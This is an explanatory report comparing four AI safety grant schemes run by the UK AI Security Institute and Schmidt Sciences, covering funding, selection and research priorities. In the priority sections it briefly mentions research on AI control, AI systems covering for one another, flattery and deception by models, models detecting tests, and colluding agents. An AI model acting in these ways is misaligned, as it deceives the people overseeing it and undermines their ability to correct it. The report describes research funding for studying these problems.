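# AI safety grants from the UK government and Schmidt Sciences: money, selection, research priorities and shared advisers

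## The four grant schemes: origins, sums and who may apply

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through their own faults. AI companies do some of this research themselves, but researchers in universities and charities need money and computing power from elsewhere. Two of the bodies that supply them are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, and Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy. Between May 2024 and July 2025 the two launched four grant schemes. AISI runs the Systemic AI Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences runs a programme that it launched as AI Safety Science and now calls Science of Trustworthy AI (the Schmidt programme), and it also helps fund the Alignment Project.

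AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It began by testing AI models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyber-attacks, and advising policymakers on the results. It later added grants, partly to reach outside researchers, including some it had not known about.

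Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded the nonprofit Schmidt Sciences in 2024. Its fields include AI, astrophysics, biosciences, climate and space. Michael Belinsky, who led the AI safety programme at its launch, said in Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) that the programme was created because none of philanthropy, the AI companies or government was paying enough for the science of AI safety.

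### Systemic AI Safety Grants

Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the first of the four schemes at the AI Seoul Summit on 22 May 2024. It funds research on systemic AI safety, which means protecting the institutions, services and infrastructure in which people use AI, rather than changing the AI model itself. The UK government's announcement, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*, gives the example of research on curbing fake images through the platforms that spread them instead of the models that generate them. The government offered up to £8.5 million and said more money might follow for the most promising proposals.

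The first competition was smaller than that headline figure. The government had committed £4 million when it opened in October 2024, and this was due to rise to £8.5 million as the scheme went on, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. AISI ran the competition with two parts of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder. The AI Safety Institute's call, *Systemic Safety Grants*, offered about 20 exploratory 12-month grants of up to £200,000 each, and AISI made 20 awards.

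Dividing £4 million by 20 gives £200,000, which is also the most any one project could receive. So either nearly every winner got the maximum or AISI spent less than the full £4 million. The published list of awards has names and titles but no sums, so £200,000 is best read as an upper limit on the average.

In May 2024, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) required applicants to have a UK base but allowed international collaborators on their teams. The final terms, in the institute's answers to applicants' questions, *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), required the project lead to work for an eligible organisation in the UK. A researcher at a research organisation abroad could be a co-lead, but could not take over if the UK lead stepped down. Up to 30% of the grant's cost could go to foreign partners, and UKRI paid the UK organisation, which passed on their share.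 These terms are consistent with *Strengthening AI resilience*, the AI Security Institute's announcement of the winners, which reported more than 300 applications from organisations "across the UK and internationally".

Applications led from abroad were therefore ineligible, so the "international" ones were presumably those with foreign partners. The awards fit this reading. Researchers at McGill University and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, share one project with the University of Oxford, and Queensland University of Technology shares another with Southampton and University College London.

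Companies could also lead projects if they could lawfully receive a British government subsidy and offer a research setting of international standing. Newtons Tree, a health-technology company, won a grant on its own, and two robotics and shipping firms, Frontier Robotics and Seabot Maritime, won one with King's College London. People without an employer could not apply. For subcontracted work, the scheme normally covered 80% of the full economic cost, which includes overheads as well as direct spending. Grantees keep the intellectual property they produce but must release any software under an open-source licence.

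Besides money, the scheme mostly offered ongoing contact with programme officers and regular meetings where grantees presented work in progress. AISI made attendance compulsory because it wanted the 20 teams to become a research community.

### The Schmidt programme

Schmidt Sciences announced its programme on 11 February 2025 together with the first winners, 27 projects sharing $10 million. That is an average of about $370,000 each, or roughly £300,000 at the time, one and a half times the maximum Systemic grant. The winners also got computing power from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and access to OpenAI's models through its API, which lets researchers' own programs query the models. It is unclear whether the $10 million includes the value of that help. If it does, the average cash grant was smaller.

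The call for proposals that Schmidt Sciences closed in May 2026 offered much larger grants. Applicants could request up to $1 million in the first tier, or $1 million to $5 million or more in the second, with funding in both tiers lasting one to three years. The funder said it preferred ambitious proposals in the upper tier. A single $5 million grant would equal half the total the programme gave its first cohort.

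The call was open worldwide to individual researchers and teams at universities, national laboratories, institutes and nonprofit research organisations. It did not list companies. Applicants could submit several proposals to each tier, whereas a Systemic applicant could lead only one.

Schmidt Sciences also capped indirect costs at 10%. Indirect costs, or overheads, are a university or institute's shared expenses, such as buildings and administration, that can't be assigned to a single project. A low cap means more of each grant goes to research, but an institution with higher overheads has to cover the difference itself.

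It offers the widest non-cash support of the four schemes. Applicants could request either money for computing or time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. The funder also offered credits for leading AI companies' models and, through its Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, help from professional software engineers. Engineering help matters because experiments on large models need a lot of careful programming, and few academic groups employ anyone to do it.

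### The Challenge Fund

AISI launched a second scheme less than a month after taking its new name. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, published on 5 March 2025, announced £5 million for research on AI misuse, the protection of critical systems and human oversight of AI. Grants ran from £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund could pay for 25 to 100 projects.

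The fund's ceiling matched that of the Systemic grants, but its eligibility rules differed. Academic institutions and nonprofits in any country could apply without a British lead, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants* page, which does not invite companies to apply. However, in a July 2025 procurement notice, the AI Security Institute (2025) marked the fund as suitable for small and medium-sized businesses and unsuitable for voluntary organisations and social enterprises. The most likely explanation is that someone ticked the wrong box on a standard form.

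AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", a member of its staff who helped improve the proposal, and offered winners the chance to work with its experts. It would consider providing computing power case by case. It paid the grants monthly in arrears, based on milestone reports, and paid in advance only in exceptional cases. Payment in arrears is a nuisance for a university and could deter a small charity without reserves from applying.

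### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest scheme opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million for research on alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend. Governments, companies and philanthropies fund the scheme jointly. Grants are usually between £50,000 and £1 million, but larger ones are possible.

The £15 million, about $20 million at the time, was a large sum for this field. Transformer, an AI news publication, compared it in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had put into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of such work and Transformer's main funder.

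The Alignment Project had broader eligibility than any of the other schemes. The AI Security Institute's official listing, *The Alignment Project*, set out three kinds of applicant. Academic institutions qualified if their own country's research agency could fund them, and nonprofits qualified if they were registered as nonprofits in their home countries. Companies could also apply, on additional terms that depended on which coalition member was providing the money. The institute's answers to applicants, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), also refer to a £315,000 threshold under UK subsidy-control rules, which is relevant to organisations engaged in economic activity.

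Start-ups could receive investment as well as grants, because private funders in the coalition could put venture capital into companies working on alignment products. *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, a forum post aimed at founders, gave a range from $100,000 for a company just starting out up to $1 million or $2 million.

AISI recommended four to six months for projects that it paid for directly and six to 24 months for the fund in general. Four to six months is very short for academic research. In the webinar for applicants, one questioner pointed out that starting within two weeks of the funding decision left no time to recruit anybody, and that each delay in hiring would shorten the time left for the project. AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes long-term capital purchases and staff training, on the grounds that projects would last only four to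 six months and teams should already have the skills.

AISI promised to cover 100% of eligible costs. For overheads, an applicant could claim nothing, claim 20% of labour costs without further paperwork, or submit its own calculation for AISI to check. For a project with £300,000 of salaries and £100,000 of other direct costs, the 20% option would provide £60,000 for overheads. Schmidt Sciences' 10% cap would allow £40,000 if it applies to direct costs. An Alignment Project applicant could also seek more than £60,000 by submitting its own calculation.

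Grantees could also receive cloud computing from Amazon Web Services, credits for AI models, and help from AISI's alignment team, both in shaping the project and in discussing ideas later. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, AISI explains that it set the mix of cash, computing credits and expert time for each project individually. Two grants of the same nominal size may therefore include different amounts of cash.

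In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 awards. On the same day it reported new partners and another £12 million, which brought the total to £27 million. The sources differ on what the £27 million covers, so dividing it by 60 to get £450,000 per project may be misleading. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes it as the "total funding available", which supports computing and collaboration as well as people's time. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also describes the £27 million as becoming available. Both announcements mention a future second round, which would have needed some of the money. But AISI later wrote on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it had "awarded" over £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round.

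If the later wording is exact, the average grant is close to £450,000, including an unknown amount of computing credits. If the first 60 projects drew only on the £15 million available at launch, the average is £250,000. The true figure could well lie between the two, but nobody outside the coalition can work it out without a list of individual sums. Even the lower estimate is more than the maximum Systemic or Challenge Fund grant.

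### The schemes compared

The table sets out the main terms. For the Schmidt programme it gives the 2026 call where that differs from the first cohort.

| Scheme | Total budget | Size of each grant | Length | Where the lead may be | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | £8.5m planned; £4m in the first phase | Up to £200,000 | 12 months | UK only, with foreign co-leads | Yes |
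| Schmidt programme | $10m for the first 27 projects | About $370,000 on average in 2025; up to $1m, or $1m to $5m and more, in 2026 | 1 to 3 years | Any country | Not among the bodies invited |
| Challenge Fund | £5m | £50,000 to £200,000 | No standard length on AISI's grants page | Any country | Not among the bodies invited |
| Alignment Project | £15m at launch; £27m by February 2026 | Usually £50,000 to £1m | 4 to 6 months if AISI pays directly; 6 to 24 months in general | Any country | Yes, on additional terms |

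The maximum grant sizes differ more than the schemes' total funds do. At any recent exchange rate, $5 million is three to four times the Alignment Project's usual maximum and nearly 20 times the maximum for either of the two smaller AISI schemes. Differences in duration widen the gap in what a team can attempt. Three years is long enough to hire a researcher and complete a line of work, even if the first idea fails and the team has to change direction. With £200,000 and 12 months, a group can do a pilot study, which is what AISI wanted from the Systemic grants.

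Companies with an idea for a safety product have fewer choices. The Alignment Project was the only one of the four schemes that clearly invited companies outside the UK to apply.

### Where the schemes stand

None of the four schemes appears to be taking applications. AISI planned for the Systemic projects to start on 5 February 2025 and run for a year, so they should be over. It planned from the start to follow them with a second phase of larger grants, and one of its main criteria for the first phase's success was finding promising directions for the second. AISI does not seem to have announced the second phase or explained what happened to the other £4.5 million.

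The Challenge Fund's results are harder still to trace. The government had promised to name successful projects within 12 weeks of the March 2025 launch, or by the end of May. But AISI accepted applications until 1 August, and no list of winners seems to have followed. It had probably rejected some applicants by then, because in its answers on the Alignment Project it addresses whether unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants could reuse their proposals. It is not publicly known how much of the £5 million AISI has spent, or on whom.

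Schmidt Sciences told applicants to its 2026 call to expect a decision in the summer. It does not appear to have published the results, but it had promised only to notify the applicants. In 2025 it announced its programme and its winners together.

Plans changed most visibly for the Alignment Project. In February 2026 both AISI and the government said that a second round would open that summer, and AISI's research page for the fund, *Our priority research areas*, still included that forecast in March. By mid-August AISI had replaced it on the fund's website with a notice that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The notice gives no reason. The first round may have used up the money. If AISI awarded all £27 million to the first 60 or so projects, a second round would have needed new contributions from the coalition. The wording does not rule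 out a later round, and AISI added that it expected to run further academic grant programmes, without saying when, how large they would be, or whether companies could apply.

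## How each scheme chooses its projects

All four schemes choose projects from written proposals. They differ mainly in who reads the proposals and whether the funder helps applicants improve them first.

### The Alignment Project

Applicants began with a short form called an expression of interest. The AI Security Institute allowed 500 words on the problem and the proposed solution, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed five earlier pieces of relevant work and chose the research priority closest to their idea. The detailed budget came later, so a failed application took much less effort than a full grant proposal would have.

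AISI first checked each applicant's eligibility, legal registration and finances. Its research sponsors, the staff who would later coach the shortlisted applicants, then judged the application forms against five criteria. The work had to be relevant to the fund's aims, feasible within the time and budget, and more than an incremental improvement on existing research. It also had to be "actionable", with tangible results and a plan for getting them to people who could use them. The fifth criterion was the team's capacity to deliver, including its track record.

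The AI Security Institute (AISI) told applicants that proposals had to meet all five criteria, and also that shortlisting was holistic. Both can be true if the criteria set a minimum and the sponsors used their overall judgement to choose among the proposals that met it. AISI said it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term benefits. It encouraged people new to alignment to apply, but warned career changers that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field.

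The first round of selection had to be quick, because applications closed on 10 September 2025 and AISI planned to give results a week later. Eight hundred full-length forms would contain nearly a million words. Applications opened on 30 July, so sponsors could have started on early submissions, but many people apply close to a deadline.

Each shortlisted applicant then had about four weeks to work with a research sponsor on a full proposal, due on 15 October. The sponsor could help narrow the question, comment on methods and risks, and match the budget to the work. A panel that excluded the sponsors would then assess the proposals and make recommendations to a "Selection Board Panel", which would decide. In its later account of the round, AISI refers to "expert reviewers and a moderation board", which may be the same two bodies under different names. Moderation in grant-making usually means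 comparing reviewers' scores so that one harsh or generous reviewer does not determine the result, but AISI does not explain what its board did.

The guidance also let each funder in the coalition score applications by its own criteria. It does not explain how AISI would combine those scores with the panel's view, or whether a funder could back a project the panel had ranked low.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%. The first stage eliminated about 700 applications and the second eliminated 41. The winning projects came from eight countries, according to the government's announcement as reproduced by Granted AI, a grant-search site. Without the number of applications from each country, it is impossible to tell whether some countries' applicants did worse than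 others.

AISI planned to notify applicants between 5 and 19 November 2025. The government announced the awards three months after that window closed, on 20 February 2026, the last day of an AI summit in India. AISI may have told applicants privately before then and held the public announcement for the summit. Six new partners joined the coalition in the meantime, and arranging their contributions may have taken time. Any delay in notifying applicants matters most to universities, which can't safely hire a researcher until they know they have the money.

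### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund had the same two stages but assessed applications as they arrived. The AI Security Institute's grants page listed two to four weeks for shortlisting, about two weeks with a research sponsor, and up to four weeks for a decision on the full application. The total would be eight to ten weeks if the final decision took the full four.

This fits the promised 12 weeks if they ran from each application rather than from the fund's launch, as the UK government's press release implied they would. The trade publication UKAuthority reported that AISI would decide within 12 weeks of submission, which makes more sense for a fund with rolling applications. If so, even someone who applied on the closing date, 1 August 2025, should have had an answer by 24 October.

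The government said it would assess proposals on their potential impact and give priority to work that would not happen without the grant. Neither the Alignment Project's criteria nor the Schmidt programme's include this second test. The test is meant to stop a funder from paying for research that someone else would have funded, but it is hard to apply because every applicant has a reason to claim that the work depends on the grant, and the strongest researchers often have other options.

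After three months the fund had received over a hundred applications, according to UK AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. Potential applicants had said the process could be clearer and faster, so AISI published guidance on costs and revised its list of priority research areas. AISI was assessing applications as they came in, so earlier applicants had written for the old list, and it invited them to reapply.

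AISI had received a hundred applications two months before the fund closed, which is not many for a fund that could support 25 to 100 projects. If no more had arrived and AISI had spent the full £5 million, about a quarter or more of the applicants would have won grants. AISI does not appear to have published a final total.

### Systemic AI Safety Grants

For the Systemic grants, AISI relied much more on outsiders. Two parts of UKRI, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, ran the assessment. According to AISI's announcement of the winners, more than 150 external reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, then judged those 82 on merit and potential impact. AISI chose the final 20.

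The Systemic grants scheme had a success rate of at most 6.7%, close to the Alignment Project's, but it rejected fewer applicants at the start and more at the end. About 27% of its applicants reached the panel, and about a quarter of those won. The Alignment Project gives every shortlisted applicant weeks of staff time, so a smaller shortlist suits it.

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) told applicants that UKRI and AISI staff could not act as reviewers at the first stage. AISI would base its final choice on the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives. It could therefore pass over a highly rated proposal if, for example, it already had several on the same subject. Many funders do this to get a balanced set of projects. AISI has not published the panel's recommendations, so outsiders cannot see how often it departed from them.

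The rules also allowed "partial randomisation" in choosing which applications went to the panel. Funders that use this method typically draw lots among proposals of similar quality. The argument for it is that small differences between reviewers' scores are often noise and a lottery doesn't favour well-known names, though a careful reader might still have found a real difference. In its account of the results, AISI credits the reviewers with the shortlist and does not mention a lottery.

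AISI wanted proposals that were innovative, relevant, feasible and actionable. It later used the same four criteria, plus a fifth, for the Alignment Project. The timetable was also tight. Applicants would hear in mid-December 2024 whether they had reached the panel, and had to supply a detailed budget by 9 January 2025. AISI planned for projects to start less than four weeks later.

### The Schmidt programme

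It is not clear how Schmidt Sciences chose its first 27 projects, though researchers probably submitted proposals. In its launch announcement in February 2025, Schmidt Sciences named several of the winners and promised "additional calls for proposals", which suggests that there had already been one. Its draft research agenda from September 2024, *SAFE-AI* (2024), also gives advice to "proposers". But the announcement did not describe a competition, and neither document shows whether anyone could apply or only researchers whom Schmidt Sciences had invited.

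The next competition was an open call, launched in March 2025, on inference-time compute, the computation a model uses to work through a problem before answering. *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) asked applicants to name the most critical safety challenge or opportunity created by inference-time compute and to explain in up to 500 words how they would address it. Schmidt Sciences planned to invite the best applicants to submit full proposals in May. The criteria included novelty, the applicant's track record and the likelihood of real progress in AI safety.

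Awards are hard to trace to a particular call. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports a $300,000 grant to Aylin Caliskan for research on motivated reasoning in language models. The subject and amount would fit the 2025 call, which offered up to $500,000 per project, but the lab does not say which call the grant came from.

For the larger 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences asked for proposals by 17 May and did not mention a preliminary round. Its staff and external reviewers would judge them "holistically", with six main considerations:

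- fit with the research agenda
- scientific quality and rigour
- potential impact
- feasibility and scope
- the team's expertise and available time
- cost-effectiveness

The call does not give weights or pass marks, so a very strong idea might make up for a weakness elsewhere. That gives reviewers more freedom than the Alignment Project's rule that a proposal must pass every test, but it also makes it harder for applicants to work out why a proposal failed.

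Schmidt Sciences used the same criteria for both funding tiers but set a higher standard for the larger one. In that tier, it gave priority to projects that were clearly a main focus of the lead researcher's work. In both tiers, it preferred collaborations between several research groups.

Schmidt Sciences also listed common reasons why proposals fail. Some lack a central focus or promise to "explore" a subject without describing any experiments. Others propose a new test for AI models without a credible argument that it measures what it should. Schmidt Sciences also advises applicants to state what they would learn if the project did not work.

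Schmidt Sciences also manages a joint call on the safety of systems in which several AI agents interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* set a deadline of 8 August 2026, with decisions due in the autumn.

### Should a funder coach its applicants?

The Alignment Project and the Challenge Fund both had AISI staff help shortlisted applicants with their proposals. This help should be most useful to people from other disciplines. An economist, for example, may have a good idea about incentives but not know which alignment problems are still open or what an experiment on a large model costs. The help lets the funder choose a promising idea and improve the plan afterwards. Without it, applicants who already know how to write for AI safety funders have an advantage.

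The drawback is that AISI helps shape the work it then judges. In the Alignment Project, a research sponsor could assess an expression of interest, help turn it into a full proposal and, if it was funded, hold monthly calls with the team. AISI kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid "advocacy bias", its term for the tendency to favour a proposal one has helped develop. This deals with the most obvious problem, but AISI does not say whether the panel included other staff, who might find it awkward to reject a colleague's project.

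Coaching can also make proposals more alike, which is a drawback for a fund that wants new ideas from other fields. An applicant who wants the money has little reason to reject a sponsor's suggestions, even when the original plan was better. The quality of the coaching probably also varies between sponsors.

There is no good evidence on how much the coaching improved the proposals. The 60% success rate at the second stage is a poor measure of this, because AISI had already picked the strongest applications and its budget grew during the round. A fair test would compare coached proposals with similar ones written without help.

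On balance, the coaching seems worthwhile for the Alignment Project, which set out to attract newcomers, provided that the final panel is independent. Schmidt Sciences offered more limited help in 2025, holding three two-hour online sessions before the deadline where any potential applicant could sign up to ask questions. These sessions avoid most of the conflict but cannot replace weeks of work on a plan.

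### What the funders disclose

AISI has published more about the Systemic grants and the Alignment Project than about the Challenge Fund. For the Schmidt programme, the table describes the 2026 call.

| Scheme | Who makes the first cut | Who makes the final decision | Applications | Shortlisted | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | AISI research sponsors | Selection board | Over 800 | 101 | 60 |
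| Challenge Fund | Not stated on the grants page | Not stated on the grants page | Over 100 in three months | No figure found | No figure found |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | External reviewers | AISI, advised by an expert panel | Over 300 | 82 | 20 |
| Schmidt programme | No separate first cut described | Not stated; staff and external reviewers assess | No figure found | No figure found | No figure found |

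Among the funders' announcements, only those for the Systemic scheme name anyone involved in the assessment, and they name only the panel's chair. None of the funders appears to have published scores or its reasons for choosing particular projects. AISI told Alignment Project applicants that it would not give individual feedback on unsuccessful applications. Shortlisted applicants got advice from their sponsors before the decision, but the 41 who were then rejected had no promise of an explanation.

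### What the advisers do

The Alignment Project's website lists seven expert advisers. UK AISI says they "will guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. Schmidt Sciences (2025) says they guide the project's "strategy and vision" and that AISI leads it. One government press release says the advisory board leads the project, but this is probably loose wording, since the application documents give the board no role in choosing projects.

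Those documents neither state nor rule out that advisers score applications. AISI has not named the expert reviewers or the members of the selection board, so outsiders cannot check whether an adviser was among them. The guidance explicitly allows funders to score applications, so on paper a funder has more power over an individual application than an adviser does.

Advisers could still affect the results without reading proposals, by helping to set AISI's research priorities. Relevance is one of the five criteria, and AISI particularly welcomed proposals that matched those priorities. It is unclear how much the advisers influenced the priorities for the first round. AISI published the priorities when it opened the fund in July 2025, so the advisers could have shaped them only if AISI had consulted them before the launch.

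## What research each scheme wants

The Alignment Project and the Schmidt programme pay for research on AI models themselves. The Systemic AI Safety Grants paid for research on the hospitals, workplaces and networks where people use the models, and the Challenge Fund covered some of each. The funders published their priorities for all four schemes. Readers can compare these with at least some of the winning projects for every scheme except the Challenge Fund.

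### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute asked applicants to work on either of two questions. One is how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, which the institute calls control in a forum version of its agenda. The other, alignment, is how to build systems that do not attempt such actions. Control does not depend on knowing a system's real aims, just as a bank's limit on how much one employee can transfer protects the bank whether or not the employee is honest.

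AISI then divided the work by academic discipline, so that researchers could go straight to the questions in their own field. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists eleven areas, including information theory, complexity theory, economics, learning theory and cognitive science, as well as more familiar AI safety subjects such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. AISI said it deliberately chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated.

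Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, is relevant because people may have to check the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The hope is that a flaw is easier to recognise when an opponent points it out than to find alone. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* asks for proofs of when such methods work, when they cannot, and how large their errors can be.

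One open problem is how to judge whether an AI system's arguments are independent. If a system gives three independent arguments that a piece of software is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is one in a thousand. If all three rest on the same measurement, the chance is still one in ten. A judge who cannot tell these cases apart will be far too confident. Adding more judges may not help, because people tend to share the same biases, and this is a good reason for the fund to recruit cognitive scientists.

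AISI acknowledged that many of its alignment questions were about debate and similar methods because its own teams and collaborators had worked on those methods. It asked readers not to treat the extra detail on them as a sign of importance. Some applicants probably did so anyway, since AISI staff would screen applications first.

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* deals with AI systems that have their own aims and act strategically. Economists have long studied similar problems between employers and workers. For example, Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker might do can get the best guaranteed result by paying a share of output. His proof assumes that no unknown action, such as sabotage, could do severe harm. AISI wants a version without that assumption, because severe harm is the main worry with AI.

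The same agenda cites earlier work by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who later won one of the grants. They study mechanism design, which means choosing rules that lead self-interested people to the result the designer wants, and information design, which means choosing who learns what. According to the AI Security Institute, their team will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time. The team will also study "memory design", since developers can make an AI system forget things, which employers can't do with workers. For instance, developers could erase a system's memory after each time it checks another system's work, which might make it harder for the two to learn to cover for each other.

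The weak point of this approach is its assumption that AI systems behave like the strategic agents in economic models. AISI says only that flattery and deception by current models are "arguably" evidence of strategic behaviour, and it lists how to model agents with limited reasoning as an open problem. If future models turn out to be erratic, rules designed for strategic agents may not constrain them.

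Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford won a grant to work on the unpredictability of training. Training adjusts a huge number of values inside a model until it performs well. Many different combinations of values, or solutions, perform about equally well, and researchers cannot easily predict which one they will get from today's optimisers, the algorithms that make the adjustments. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser, Energy Conserving Descent, that should reach different solutions with known probabilities. The team will test it at a meaningful scale and see whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones.

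Knowing the probabilities would help only if researchers could also tell which solutions were aligned, and nobody can yet do that reliably. The team will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance, which would be useful to any developer, including one with no interest in safety. Still, a fund looking beyond the usual AI safety researchers should attract ideas like this.

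Other awards address more central questions. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's department of management science and engineering, describes two. Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, and John Duchi will lead a study of what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences.

AISI says the 60 projects span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, but its announcement does not include a count for each field. AISI chose its examples to show the range of the awards, so they are a poor guide to how the awards are divided among fields, though they do show that some of the money went to the disciplines AISI set out to recruit.

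### The Schmidt programme

At the launch in February 2025, Schmidt Sciences said that its first 27 projects would develop practical methods for testing and evaluating large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Many of the titles in its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* fit that description. Two are about contamination, which occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its score. But the cohort also included work on formal verification of software and on defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system processes.

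The next call was on inference-time compute. Models that reason at length before answering usually write out their reasoning, which people can check, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Schmidt Sciences lists 20 projects from this call, and at least five of the titles concern whether people can read, trust or monitor such reasoning. Another title concerns motivated reasoning, so Aylin Caliskan's grant almost certainly came from this call.

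Schmidt Sciences' 2026 agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, is much broader. Its first aim is to explain and forecast misalignment. For example, a model might learn to win users' approval instead of helping them, and the two could look identical in training and diverge only later. The second is to develop better tests, and remedies that change what a model learns and not only what it says. The third is to oversee AI systems with abilities beyond those of their human supervisors, and to deal with risks from many systems interacting.

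Schmidt Sciences asks for tests with two kinds of validity, both familiar from psychology. Construct validity means that a test measures what it claims to measure. An honesty test that counts every wrong answer to a factual question as a lie is partly measuring knowledge, because an honest model that knows little will do badly. Predictive validity means that the result forecasts how the model will behave in use. A test can have construct validity without predictive validity. For instance, a good measure of honesty in short conversations might not predict much about the honesty of an AI agent that works alone for a day.

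Schmidt Sciences also wants tests that remain informative when developers train their models to pass them, and when models can detect that they are being tested. These demands are sensible, but academics will find it hard to show that a test predicts how models behave with real users, because AI companies hold most of the data on that behaviour. Schmidt Sciences' credits let researchers run the models but don't give them that data.

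Schmidt Sciences notes that most work on overseeing stronger systems has been theoretical, and it wants experiments that show when the proposed methods work and when they fail. AISI's agenda gives far more space to unsolved theoretical problems. The two kinds of work complement each other, since a proof may rest on assumptions that fail in practice and experimental results from today's models may not hold for stronger ones.

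In June 2026, Schmidt Sciences and its partners announced up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Most groups of agents today work for a single person or company, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* says the call is about agents that belong to different owners and meet on shared networks. Such agents might collude or come into conflict even if each is safe on its own. The foundation and its partners invited work in four areas: places to test groups of agents, the science of agent networks, infrastructure for agents, and oversight and control.

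Five of the first 27 project titles had already mentioned multiple agents, so this was not entirely new. The maximum grant was $1 million over one or two years, well below the upper tier of Schmidt Sciences' main 2026 call.

### Systemic AI Safety Grants

UK AISI explains systemic safety by contrasting it with its own model testing. A model test might measure how much an AI system could help someone carry out a cyber-attack, while a systemic project would examine how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to that attack and how to protect it, possibly using AI. When the scheme opened in 2024, AISI wanted to prepare for a large increase in AI use over the following two to five years. In the first phase, it wanted to understand the risks in key sectors and find promising remedies.

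Most of the 20 projects fit this plan well. The AI Security Institute's list of awards includes four on problems that improving the AI model could leave largely unsolved. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute are studying how AI-generated disinformation during a security incident could lead to public disorder. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI failures and learn from them. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London is studying what workplaces need in order to counter AI risks, and Newtons Tree's project is on the use and oversight of language models in clinical care.

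A few projects fit the definition less easily. At Oxford, Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang are working on how AI systems should handle hard choices. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equal. An AI system that recognised such cases might refer them to a person instead of choosing an option itself. Because this research is about how AI systems make decisions, it would suit the Alignment Project at least as well, but AISI had not yet launched that fund.

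Three more projects, at Edinburgh, Leeds and King's College London, are about how AI agents cooperate or compete. AISI had invited work on interacting agents, so these fit the scheme, though the researchers could equally have applied to the 2026 multi-agent call. But none of the titles mentions energy grids, which AISI often gives as an example of a system at risk. The Health and Safety Executive's project on high-hazard industries may partly cover them.

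### The Challenge Fund

The Challenge Fund's priorities were safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards are measures that stop people from using a model to cause harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Societal resilience is close to the subject of the Systemic grants, and control and alignment became the subjects of the Alignment Project.

The AI Security Institute told applicants that it might use their research to test models and advise on policy. This and the £200,000 limit suggest that it wanted results it could apply fairly soon. The fund's most distinctive subject was protection against misuse. Without a list of winners, we can't tell which of the four subjects received money.

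### Four imagined proposals

Suppose that all four schemes were open and that the applicants were eligible for each of them.

For example, a hospital safety specialist might want to study whether nurses notice when an AI system for prioritising emergency patients fails on a busy night, and whether they can fall back on the old procedure. This project belongs with the Systemic grants because the remedy lies largely in how the hospital works. The Challenge Fund might take it under societal resilience. Schmidt Sciences would probably want a different project, such as one on whether laboratory tests of the AI system predicted the failure.

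The Alignment Project is the natural choice for a mathematician who hopes to prove that a person with limited time can reach the right answer by judging a debate between two stronger AI systems, because its complexity-theory agenda contains several versions of this problem. The Challenge Fund's alignment strand is another option. Schmidt Sciences is also interested in the question, but the mathematician would have a better chance there with a colleague who could test the result on real models.

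Another team plans to give a dozen models a set of safety tests and compare the scores with the models' behaviour over six months of ordinary use. This study of predictive validity fits the Schmidt programme's 2026 call almost word for word. The Alignment Project would be a realistic second choice, because benchmark design and evaluation is one of its eleven research areas.

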